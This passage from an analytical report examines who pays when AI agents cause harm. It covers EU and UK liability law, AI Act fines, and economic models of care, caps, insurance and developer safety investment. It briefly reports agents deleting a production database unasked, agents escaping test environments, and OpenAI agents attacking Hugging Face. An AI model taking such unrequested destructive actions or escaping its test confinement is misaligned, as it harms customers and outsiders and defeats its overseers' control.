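These claims now fall under national fault law, which varies by country. German law mainly protects interests such as health and property, so a clinic suing Anysphere for a day's lost income would usually fail. Some German courts have treated deleting data from a disk as damage to the disk owner's property, but a clinic does not own the cloud provider's disks. French law compensates purely financial losses, but since 2024 France's highest court has allowed a supplier to apply the liability limits in its contract to an outsider whose claim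 relies on a breach of that contract. Anysphere's cap might therefore apply to a French clinic that never agreed to it.

Another gap is harm that agents cause during testing, before commercial release. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who is responsible for it. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive anyway, because it is a company. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability law that covers testing and development.

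### Fines under the AI Act

As Kokalari says, the AI Act sets rules for AI companies, but its fines go to public budgets and do not compensate anyone. If the Commission fined Anthropic over a model that had deleted the clinics' records, the clinics would receive none of the money.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require providers to reduce risks or restrict access. If a provider intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. The AI Act sets a higher maximum, 7% or €35 million, for prohibited practices such as certain kinds of manipulation.

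Fines under the EU's AI Act can deter conduct that wouldn't lead to a lawsuit, because the European Commission can act even when no victim has enough money at stake to sue. But the size of a fine isn't tied to the amount of harm. A provider can be fined for ignoring a request for information even if nobody has lost anything, but if it has met its duties under the act, it can't be fined when its model deletes many databases. The act's duties for high-risk systems, which could cover some agents, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

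A breach of the act could still help an injured person sue. If the provider broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the Product Liability Directive requires the court to presume that the product was defective. A business can't rely on this presumption, but it could offer the breach as evidence of fault under national law.

The first test may involve agents that escaped from test environments. Stanciuc wrote in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. Those inquiries seem to have been preliminary, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. They may have a defense, because the act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. The Commission would have to show that the exemption did not apply, or that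 the companies had broken a duty related to models already on the market.

### Unfair terms in the United Kingdom

English law lets judges reject unreasonable liability limits even between businesses. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier can never exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. If it uses its own standard terms, any limit on its liability for other losses must be reasonable, and the supplier must prove that it is. When judging a cap, the court considers what the supplier could afford and whether it could have bought insurance.

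In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated a council's population, so the council set a local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000, but the courts held the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the contract price against a claim for millions, because two experienced businesses had negotiated the deal. A small company that clicks through a coding tool's terms without negotiating has a better argument against a cap than Watford had.

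It may be unable to make that argument, because the act's main controls don't apply if English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it. If the parties don't choose a law, a service contract usually follows the law of the supplier's home country. Those controls may therefore not protect a British company buying from an American vendor, even if the contract names English law.

Consumers have stronger protection, which a foreign choice of law can't remove if the contract is closely connected with the UK. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, unfair terms do not bind consumers. If an app damages a consumer's device or other digital content because the trader failed to take reasonable care, the trader must repair the damage or pay for it. A consumer in Manchester could use this rule to claim for deleted photos but, unlike the consumer in Munich, would need to show carelessness and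 could claim only against the company that supplied the app under the contract.

### UK product liability and its reform

The UK's strict product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, still follows the EU's 1985 rules. It covers injury and damage to private property above £275, but not deleted data. It applies to "goods", which probably excludes software supplied only online, so even a patient injured by an agent's error might have to prove negligence. As Reed and colleagues explain, liability for a machine's failure depends on what its user could foresee and which precautions the user took.

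Northern Ireland is an exception because it must also implement the new EU directive by December 9, 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Once it does, a consumer in Belfast could have a claim for deleted photos that the one in Manchester lacks.

In 2025, the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing the 1987 act, including how it should deal with software and AI. It planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026, and Parliament would have to pass any major change. The Mills Review, which the Financial Conduct Authority published in 2026, warned that regulators may be unable to identify who is responsible when a financial firm delegates decisions to an AI agent.

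## Calculating whether a safeguard pays for the party that could build it

A company's financial reason to build a safeguard depends partly on its share of the loss, so the place to start is one loss with all the payments added up. (The figures are invented except where they come from a named source.)

### One loss, added up

Suppose an agent deletes a company's production database, costing it $300,000 in rebuilding work and canceled orders. The company pays its tool vendor $2,400 a year and its cloud provider $6,000, and both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. Even if both suppliers were at fault and neither contract excludes the loss, the company can recover at most $8,400, or 2.8% of its loss.

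Now suppose the company has insurance that covers the deletion, with a $250,000 limit and a $25,000 deductible. The deductible leaves $275,000, of which the insurer pays $250,000, so the company bears $50,000 of the loss. The insurer can still recover at most $8,400 through subrogation.

| Party | Pays without insurance | Pays with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | $291,600 | $50,000 |
| Insurer | Nothing | $241,600 |
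| Cloud provider | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Tool vendor | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Model developer | Nothing | Nothing |

Insurance takes most of the loss off the customer but does not increase what the suppliers pay. The vendor, whose product deleted the database, bears 0.8% of the loss with or without insurance.

### How a partial share reduces spending on care

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out a simple model of how liability affects precautions. A party spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as spending rises, and an accident does harm *H*. Society wants the lowest total of precautions and expected harm:

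**x + p(x)H**

Spending more makes sense as long as another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. A party that pays for the whole loss faces the same total as society, so it chooses the same level of care. A party that bears only a share *s* of the loss minimizes a different total:

**x + p(x)sH**

The party that could build the safeguard pays its full cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it stops spending sooner than it would if it got the full benefit. Suppose a deletion that would cause $300,000 in damage has a 4% chance of happening each year, and every $1,000 of yearly spending on the safeguard halves that chance.

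| Yearly spending on care | Chance of a deletion | Total cost to a party that bears the whole loss | Total cost if it bears 25% | Total cost if a cap limits it to $2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | $12,000 | $3,000 | **$96** |
| $1,000 | 2% | $7,000 | **$2,500** | $1,048 |
| $2,000 | 1% | $5,000 | $2,750 | $2,024 |
| $3,000 | 0.5% | **$4,500** | $3,375 | $3,012 |
| $4,000 | 0.25% | $4,750 | $4,188 | $4,006 |

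The party that bears the whole loss spends $3,000. The party that bears a quarter of it spends $1,000, which leaves the risk four times as high, and the party with the cap spends nothing.

A cap also distorts which losses a vendor tries to prevent. A vendor with a $2,400 cap bears all of a $2,000 loss, 8% of a $30,000 loss and 0.8% of a $300,000 loss, so it has little more reason to prevent the largest loss than the smallest. It also gains nothing by making a large loss smaller if the loss stays above the cap. If a backup cut the damage from $300,000 to $20,000, the vendor would still owe $2,400.

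The vendor's real share is lower still, because some customers never claim. Shavell gives an example in which $1 of care would turn a certain $100 loss into a 1% chance of one, but suing costs the victim $200. Nobody would sue, so the injurer wouldn't spend the dollar, and society would lose $100. If victims always sued, the injurer would take care, and the expected total cost, including care and legal costs, would be $4. A customer who can recover at most $2,400 from a tool vendor is in much the same position, since a lawyer would cost more than that.

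### A vendor's decision

If a vendor has 10,000 customers, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of a deletion that costs $150,000 on average, the vendor can expect 50 deletions a year. An approval step that the agent can't bypass would cut the chance to 0.1%, or 10 deletions a year, and prevent $6 million of customer losses. Under a $2,400 liability cap, the 40 prevented deletions would save the vendor at most $96,000.

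The vendor also loses business when its agent destroys data. The safeguard pays if the profit lost per deletion is at least:

**(cost of the safeguard ÷ deletions prevented) − cap**

If the safeguard costs $200,000 a year, it is worthwhile for the vendor only if the vendor loses at least $2,600 per deletion. That is slightly more than one customer's yearly fee, and a customer whose database has been deleted may well leave. If the safeguard costs $2 million, the vendor would need to lose $47,600 per deletion, or nearly 20 years of one customer's fees. Even at that price, the safeguard would prevent three times as much loss as it costs.

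The $47,600 is an average, so most of the loss could come from one notorious incident. If 39 of the 40 deletions cost the vendor no business, the other would have to cost it about $1.9 million, roughly what 800 customers pay in a year. A deletion as widely discussed as the one at PocketOS might do that. But many people who discussed that case blamed the customer or the cloud provider, which would limit the tool vendor's lost sales.

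Customers could also reward the vendor by paying more for a safer product. The $2 million safeguard costs $200 per customer and reduces each customer's expected uninsured loss by about $590 a year, so a well-informed customer without insurance should accept a $200 price increase. Shavell finds that when customers can see each product's risk, companies take the right amount of care even without liability. But if customers know only the average risk across the market, a company can't charge more for being safer, so without liability it takes no care.

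The market for coding agents seems closer to the second case. At these rates, a typical customer would see one deletion every 200 years with the riskier product and one every 1,000 years with the safer one, so customers would learn little from experience about which is safer. Vendors could publish the rates, but customers would have trouble checking them.

Making a model provider fully liable might raise its fees without changing investment in safety. This happens in one version of the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026).

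### When both sides can take care

The customer can often reduce the risk too. If it spends *y* on care, the probability of harm depends on what both sides do, and the goal for society is to minimize **x + y + p(x, y)H**. Suppose an approval step costs the vendor $100 a year per customer, restricting the agent's keys costs the customer $500 in staff time, and a deletion costs $300,000.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of a deletion | Expected loss | Total |
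|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 1% | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Restricted keys only | $500 | 0.5% | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Approval step only | $100 | 0.4% | $1,200 | $1,300 |
| Both | $600 | 0.1% | $300 | $900 |

Both precautions are worth having, but several obvious ways of dividing the loss produce only one of them.

| Who bears the loss | Does the vendor add the approval step? | Does the customer restrict keys? | Total |
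|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | No | Yes | $2,000 |
| Vendor | Yes | No | $1,300 |
| Half each | Yes | No | $1,300 |
| Vendor, unless the customer was careless | Yes | Yes | $900 |
| Customer, unless the vendor was careless | Yes | Yes | $900 |

If the vendor pays for every deletion, the customer has no financial reason to spend $500 on its keys. In Shavell's model, too, victims who expect full compensation take no care. Real customers would probably still take a little care, since a payment months later doesn't bring back clients who left in the meantime.

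Splitting the loss in half doesn't solve this. Once the vendor has added the approval step, restricted keys prevent another $900 of expected loss, but the customer saves only $450 of that. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that under a fixed split both sides generally take too little care, because each saves only a fraction of the loss it prevents.

The last two rules work because they make liability depend on conduct. When the vendor pays unless the customer was careless, a customer that spends $500 to restrict its keys recovers any loss, while a careless customer bears $1,200 of expected losses itself. The vendor expects to pay for any remaining deletions, so it adds the approval step.

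These rules require a court to decide which precautions were worth their cost and whether each side took them. If courts misjudge how careful a company was, companies can also become too cautious, since extra precautions reduce the chance of a wrong finding against them. For example, a vendor might ask engineers to approve every file change, and they would soon click through the requests without reading them.

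A business that chooses to use an AI agent can decide how far to rely on it, so Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would reduce the developer's liability to the business in proportion to the business's own carelessness. The better the information the developer provides, the more care the business should have to take. A patient who doesn't know that a doctor uses an agent can't take precautions against it, so the case for making the developer and the doctor pay is stronger. Herbosch still wouldn't necessarily make them pay for all the harm, because AI agents can also produce benefits for society that their makers and users can't charge for.

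The best liability rule may change as agents improve. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who receives an AI system's recommendation and can spend resources to check it. If the expert is liable for harm to clients, the expert has the right incentive to check. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest in accuracy, but the expert checks less. Expert liability is better only when checking is critical, and developer liability is better once the technology is accurate enough.

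Improvements can also backfire in this model. A more accurate system can lead experts to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile, and experts who are better at checking can lead the developer to invest less in accuracy. The results apply best to an agent that waits for approval before running a command, because an engineer can't prevent a deletion by checking the command afterward.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

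A well-known shortcut avoids measuring everyone's care. When either party could have prevented an accident, it places the loss on the one who could have done so at the lowest cost, often called the cheapest or least-cost avoider. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed it in *The costs of accidents* (1970), arguing that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them as far as it fairly can. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) revised the test to look for the party best placed to compare those two costs.

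In the approval-step example, the least-cost avoider test selects the vendor, whose precaution is cheaper and more effective. The total cost is then $1,300, although it could have been $900. Shavell points out that the test assumes either party's care can prevent the accident by itself. With AI agents, one precaution often leaves a risk that another could reduce.

People also disagree about who the cheapest avoider is. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that it is generally the developer of the agent or AI system, which controls the training and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a securities firm that uses a generic AI model. The firm has a compliance team and is far more likely than the developer to be good at preventing securities law violations. Both arguments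 can be right because some risks, such as a tendency to delete things unasked, come from the model, while others, such as a breach of trading rules, depend on what the firm does with the model's answer.

Some losses don't fit either description. *Acting with AI* gives the example of an agent that searches several airlines and then books a flight, and warns that the user and the developer may both be unable to see how one step led to the next. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites an argument that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control. Sharing liability would weaken both sides' incentives, as the half-each rule does, unless each side's share depended on what it had done.

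*Delegation Rights* would divide responsibility by type of failure. The company that provides the agent would be responsible for out-of-scope actions and missing logs, the host platform for negligent interface security, and the account holder for knowingly overriding required warnings. In the PocketOS case, Anysphere would probably be responsible because nobody asked for the deletion. Railway might also be responsible if its token screen was negligent.

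A correct test can still fail if the parties can't predict its result. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) study accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows the other's costs. Each pays for its own precautions, but these also reduce the other's expected liability. Both therefore spend too little, which they call "the tragedy of common safety". Fines for unsafe conduct avoid this problem, because a company pays the fine whether or not an accident happens and can't rely on someone else's care. Another solution is to let a party that takes precautions recover the cost from the other.

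Their typical cases involve people who have no time to talk, such as the crews of two barges about to collide. AI companies have time to agree on who will do what. But a tool vendor and a cloud provider often have no contract with each other, even when they share thousands of customers, and may not know what the other's safeguards would cost.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company's assets also limit what it pays, even if no contract does. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that a party with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. The party is "judgment proof" for the remaining $70,000. Under strict liability, a party with fewer assets takes less care.

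Suppose a new law made the vendor with 10,000 customers fully liable for the deletions they suffer. Without the approval step, it would owe $7.5 million for 50 deletions, but it has only $3 million. If it built the $2 million version, it would have $1 million left and would owe $1.5 million for the 10 deletions that still happened. If we ignore its income for the year, the vendor goes bankrupt either way, so its owners gain nothing from preventing $6 million of losses. They would still build the $200,000 version, which would leave the company with $1.3 million after it paid for the 10 deletions.

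A negligence rule could lead this vendor to build even the expensive safeguard. If courts treated the $2 million approval step as reasonable care, the vendor would owe nothing after building it and would keep its remaining $1 million. Shavell finds that the judgment-proof problem is smaller under negligence because taking enough care removes the liability altogether instead of only making it less likely.

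A company with few assets also has less reason to buy liability insurance. If the party with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for harm it would never have had to compensate. A law can require insurance, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe the level of care. When they can't, the requirement weakens the incentive to take care. An insurer can easily confirm that an approval step exists, but judging how well a developer trained its model to avoid destructive actions would be much harder.

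For catastrophic losses, even large companies are judgment proof. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The largest AI developers have far more than that, but a bad enough accident could still cause losses greater than their assets.

### How often people use the agent

Expected losses also depend on how much work people give the agent. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how liability rules affect both care and the level of an activity. If one task in a million causes a $300,000 deletion, the expected loss is $0.30 per task. That risk is worth taking for a task that saves $5 of staff time, but not for an hourly tidying of log files that saves $0.10 each time.

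A customer that bears the loss and knows the risk would stop the hourly tidying. If the vendor bears the loss and charges a flat subscription, the customer has no reason to stop, because extra tasks cost the customer nothing. If the vendor adds $0.30 to the price of each task, the customer again pays the real cost. Usage-based pricing can therefore discourage tasks that aren't worth their risk, even though it also lets vendors profit from failed attempts.

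Under a negligence rule, a party that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it can profit from an activity that is a net loss to society. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity that is worth 100 to the person who does it, requires 80 in precautions, and causes 30 in expected harm to someone else. The person carries on because they gain 20, even though society loses 10. The dental software company could do the same if it took reasonable care but ran its agent constantly, leaving the clinics to bear the remaining risk of lost appointments.

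When both sides choose their level of activity, no liability rule based only on care can lead both to choose the right level. Each would have to bear the whole loss, and they can't both do so if one compensates the other.

A company must also decide how often a person should review what the agent does. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a formula for the expected cost per action:

**c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)**

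Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* measures how much errors spread through later unreviewed actions. Suppose a review costs $1 and *β* is 1.5. The cheapest choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed if the expected harm is $0.30, and 8% if it is $0.80. If the expected harm is above $1, the company should review everything.

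Suppose the true harm is $0.80 per action, but $0.50 of it falls on the company's clients. A company that considers only its own $0.30 will leave 78% of actions unreviewed, when leaving 8% unreviewed would be best for everyone. As Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has measured *h* or *β* for agents in real use, so a company can't yet use the formula to decide how many reviewers to hire.

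### Token permissions, delayed deletion and model training

A token that can't delete databases limits the damage an agent can do without making the agent more reliable. The cloud provider has to offer such tokens and the customer has to choose them, so neither can prevent the loss alone. Suppose the provider already offers them. Each year, setting them up takes $200 of an engineer's time and cuts the chance of a $300,000 deletion from 0.2% to 0.1%, which prevents $300 of expected loss.

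With the caps and insurance from the first example, a customer without insurance saves about $292 by using narrow tokens, so it sets them up. An insured customer, who bears only $50,000 of a deletion, saves $50 and doesn't. The insurer saves about $242, so it could offer a $175 discount for narrow tokens that would leave both it and the customer better off. The cloud provider saves at most $6 per customer. If redesigning a confusing token screen would reduce the risk by the same amount, a provider with 10,000 customers could justify spending at most $60,000 a year on it, unless the old screen also cost it business.

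The cloud provider is probably the cheapest avoider when the safeguard is delayed deletion, because one change protects all its customers. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 customers lose a database each year, and a 48-hour delay costs $30,000 a year in extra storage. If the delay cuts each loss from $300,000 to $2,000, it prevents almost $3 million of damage a year. The provider's liability per deletion falls from the $6,000 cap to $2,000, which saves it $40,000 a year, $10,000 more than the storage costs.

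If the contract excludes liability for lost data, as Railway's enterprise agreement does, delaying deletions saves the provider nothing in liability. The delay is then justified only if each deletion would otherwise cost the provider $3,000 in profit, equal to half a year's fees. That is a fairly small loss, and the delay also spares the provider emergency recovery work. This may help explain why Railway extended its delay to API deletions so soon after the PocketOS incident.

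Better model training can protect customers who neglect every other precaution, but the developer has the least financial stake in their losses. Suppose $4 million of training a year would cut the chance of a $150,000 deletion from 0.2% to 0.15% for each of 200,000 businesses. This would prevent 100 deletions and $15 million of losses. Even if tool vendors recovered from the developer the full $2,400 they pay per deletion, the training would save the developer only $240,000 in liability. To justify the cost, each prevented deletion would also have to save the developer $37,600 in lost profit.

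The developer might lose much less than that. A customer who abandons a coding tool after a deletion may switch to another that runs on the same model, in which case the developer loses no business. But the developer has another reason to pay for the training if a model that follows instructions more reliably sells better.

The value of training also depends on what other safeguards exist. If every cloud provider delayed deletions and each loss fell to $2,000, the same $4 million would prevent only $200,000 of damage. But a delay at the cloud provider can't recall an email, reverse a payment or restore a table that an agent has emptied, so the case for training is strongest for mistakes like these.

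## How fees and competition pass the cost back to developers

A model developer that owes nothing for accidents can still earn more by preventing them. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice about cancellations, which costs the agency $10 for every 1,000 conversations. If a safer model would cut this to $6, the agency should be willing to pay up to $4 more per 1,000 conversations to use it. The agency might also switch to a competitor if its current developer's model never improves.

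This works only if the agency can tell which model is safer and bears the accident costs itself. It also needs an alternative, such as another model or human staff, or it can't refuse to pay a high price for an unsafe model.

### From safety work to fees

Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at Sofia University, works through this incentive mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One developer supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies, and the firms pay for all accidents. They act in this order:

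1. The developer invests in safety, for example by collecting more training data.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each firm does further safety training of its own.
4. The firms compete by deciding how much to sell.

Everyone tries to maximize profit and anticipates the later steps. A firm's cost per sale, before the fee, is:

**c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β**

Here *n* is the developer's safety work and *k* is the firm's own. *a* is the cost that would remain even with perfect training, *b* is the extra cost of poor training, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces that extra cost. The developer's data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data, so *ρ* is between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, 25 units of the developer's work have the same effect for a firm as 5 units of its own, but the developer's work helps every firm.

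Each firm has a target level of safety and does whatever work the developer has left undone:

**target = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))**

The target rises with *A*, the profit a firm gains from a lower cost per sale, and falls with *λ*, the price of a unit of its safety work.

The developer benefits from its own work through the fee. If the model is worth *S* to each of *m* firms, after accident costs, running costs and the firm's own safety work, and the developer's bargaining power is *φ*, then under subscription fees:

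**developer's profit = mφS − cost of its safety work**

### Why the developer stops too soon

The developer pays for all of its safety work but receives only the share *φ* of what that work is worth to the firms. Suppose there are ten firms with a safety target of 8, *ρ* is 0.5, and the developer has half the bargaining power. A unit of safety work costs anyone $100,000, and the model starts with one free unit. The firms' services are fairly similar (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). Tsoy's formulas then give these results:

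| Arrangement | Developer spends on safety | Firms spend on safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach the target | $2.4 million | $3.0 million | $5.4 million |
| Subscription fees | $0.5 million | $5.5 million | $6.0 million |
| Fees per token | $0.2 million | $6.4 million | $6.5 million |

Under subscription fees, the firms would save $2.5 million if the developer invested another $1.9 million. Together, they would be willing to pay for that investment, but each firm bargains separately, and only after the developer has invested.

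Token fees weaken the developer's incentive further because they raise the firm's cost of every sale. The firm sells less and loses market share to its rivals, so each $1 the developer collects in token fees reduces the firm's profit by about $1.52. A $1 subscription fee reduces it by exactly $1. Under token fees, the developer therefore keeps only 33 cents of each dollar of value it creates, compared with 50 cents under subscriptions.

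All three arrangements in the table produce equally safe products, because the firms make up for any safety work the developer doesn't do. The developer's low investment only makes safety more expensive. But with enough firms, the developer's work can exceed the firms' safety target, and the firms then do none of their own. Anything the developer leaves out then makes the products less safe. Products also become less safe when the developer leaves faults that the firms can't fix. For example, a tool vendor can add an approval step to its product but usually can't retrain someone else's model.

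### Why competing firms do more than suits them

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. When every firm improves, much of this advantage cancels out. In the example, a firm gains seven times as much from cutting its own costs as the whole industry does. If *β* is 1, its safety target is about 2.6 times the level that would maximize the industry's combined profit. With only two firms, the target would be about 1.3 times that level.

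Customers benefit from some of this apparent excess. The ten firms' target is only about 1.2 times the level that maximizes the combined benefit to firms and their customers, although that measure leaves out harm to customers from accidents. Competition doesn't always increase safety. Adding firms lowers each firm's target, because each sells less and so has fewer accidents to prevent.

### What changes when the developer is liable

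In an appendix, Tsoy assumes the developer pays for some of the accidents and finds that moving the liability alone changes the fee but not the investment. To see why, suppose that for every 1,000 conversations, the model saves a firm $100, costs the developer $20 to run, and causes accidents that cost $10. The firm and the developer split the gain equally.

| Who pays for accidents | Fee if accidents cost $10 | Developer's profit | Fee if accidents cost $6 | Developer's profit |
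|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $55 | $35 | $57 | $37 |
| Developer | $65 | $35 | $63 | $37 |

Safety work that prevents $4 of accidents earns the developer $2 whether the firm or the developer is liable. If the firm is liable, it pays the developer $2 more for the safer model. A liable developer saves the $4 itself but has to lower its fee by $2.

A law that creates new liability, rather than shifting existing liability between parties, can increase or reduce investment in safety. It gives everyone more to gain from preventing accidents, but it also adds the cost of accidents that no training can prevent. That cost makes the model less profitable, which reduces the return on safety work.

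In the approval-step example, by contrast, making the vendor pay for every deletion removed the customer's reason to restrict its keys. The results differ because Tsoy's developer and firms bargain over the firms' safety work as well as the fee. Most small customers accept published terms without bargaining, so moving liability could still change how careful they are.

The two arrangements also stop being equivalent if the firm can't see how safe the model is. Suppose the firm expects $10 of accidents whatever the developer does. If the firm is liable, the fee stays at $55 and the developer earns nothing from making the model safer, whereas if the developer is liable, the fee stays at $65 and the developer keeps the whole $4. Liability therefore matters most for failures that customers can't easily measure, such as a deletion that a typical business might see once in 200 years.

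### When a weak safety rule backfires

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety investment as long as everyone stays in the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a different result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Revenue rises with safety, and the two agree on how to split it before either invests.

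In a simple case, they split revenue equally, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Safety the developer provides | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

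Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever the developer provides, so the developer invests to raise revenue. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.40, the developer can invest nothing and still collect half the revenue from a product at that level. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone backfires.

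Rules that bind both the developer and the specialist can leave both better off. Each would profit if both did more, but without a rule the specialist would cut back once the developer had invested.

The results differ from Tsoy's partly because the parties agree on money at different times. Tsoy's firms bargain after the developer has invested, so a developer that leaves them more work gets a lower fee. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer has already secured its share when it invests. Costs also contribute to the difference. Tsoy's firms face a constant price for safety work and fill any gap up to their target even without a rule, so a standard below that target has no effect. Tsoy also notes that Laufer and colleagues do not directly model competition between specialists.

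A tool vendor that can renegotiate its fee with each new model is closer to Tsoy's firms, while one with a long-term revenue-sharing deal is closer to the specialist. A weak rule aimed only at vendors with long-term deals could let the developer do less on safety.

### Benefits that go to someone else

*Delegation Rights* models an agent that works inside a user's account on someone else's platform, such as a shopping agent at an online store. The user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest, then bargain over how to split the value they have created. Each receives its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join the deal.

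Under this division, the agent's provider receives one-third of the benefit of reducing risk. If $1 million of safety work would prevent $2 million of harm, the provider would gain about $667,000, which alone wouldn't justify the cost. Giving users a right to bring their own agents encourages the provider to invest more overall, because the platform can no longer threaten to block the agent after it has been built, but the provider's share of the benefit from lower risk is still one-third.

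The paper's solution is to protect access only for agents that meet a safety standard. The best version did better than full platform control or full user control in 13 of 14 variants of the model. The researchers chose the numbers for these simulations rather than estimating them from a real market. The simulations also use a single variable for the provider's work on safety and on usefulness, so they can't show how much of any extra investment would go to safety.

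One-third may be too high an estimate when the harm falls on outsiders. The model subtracts their losses from the value that the three parties divide, but outsiders, such as a clinic's patients, take no part in the bargaining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Harm that firms don't pay for can also reverse Tsoy's result about competition. In the ten-firm example, the firms invest too little for society once their customers bear more than about 41 cents of uncompensated harm for each $1 of accident costs the firms bear. (This assumes that better training could prevent nearly all of both.)

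### Customers who can't easily leave

Concentrated supply can lead to more safety work in Tsoy's model, because a developer with more bargaining power keeps more of the value of that work. In the ten-firm example, a rise in bargaining power from 50% to 80% would triple the developer's safety spending under subscriptions to $1.5 million. Competition from other developers lowers fees but leaves safety investment roughly unchanged, as long as switching is costly enough to keep developers from competing away all their profits.

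This depends on customers paying for safety they can see. If they learn about a model's risks only when something goes wrong, the developer's incentive comes from the fear of losing them afterward, which high switching costs reduce. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%. Customers have built it into the systems that test and release their software, and PitchBook expects the cost of switching to outlast any model's lead on benchmarks. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic needs to become so integrated into its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible.

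Some customers seem able to switch, at least to save money. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the startup Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). That threat pushes developers to cut prices, but it would reward safety only if the cheaper models were at least as safe.

### Losses too large for a fee

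Tsoy's model covers frequent, fairly small errors that decline steadily with more training data, but not catastrophic risks. Fees are a poor incentive to prevent catastrophes because of the judgment-proof problem, in which a customer won't pay more for a safeguard than the customer itself stands to lose.

Anthropic has told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It may have reasons beyond profit to reduce those risks because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). None of the economic models above includes this duty. But the duty doesn't set how much profit Anthropic must give up, and Mowshowitz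 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

### Whether buyers reward safety

The Hugging Face attack offers a rough test of whether buyers leave a developer after an incident. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack in July 2026, yet Mowshowitz says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter, mainly because its models were weaker than its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. Any customers OpenAI lost over the attack were evidently too few to give Anthropic a clear advantage, but OpenAI might have grown even faster if the attack hadn't happened. The attack also hit an outsider, so OpenAI's customers had less reason to leave than if the agents had deleted those customers' data.

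In *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, security professionals told Tredger (2026) that the incident had changed how businesses talk about agents without reducing their interest in them. Several of these professionals work for companies that sell security products, and they gave opinions rather than sales figures. Even if they are right, businesses could still become choosier about which agents they buy.

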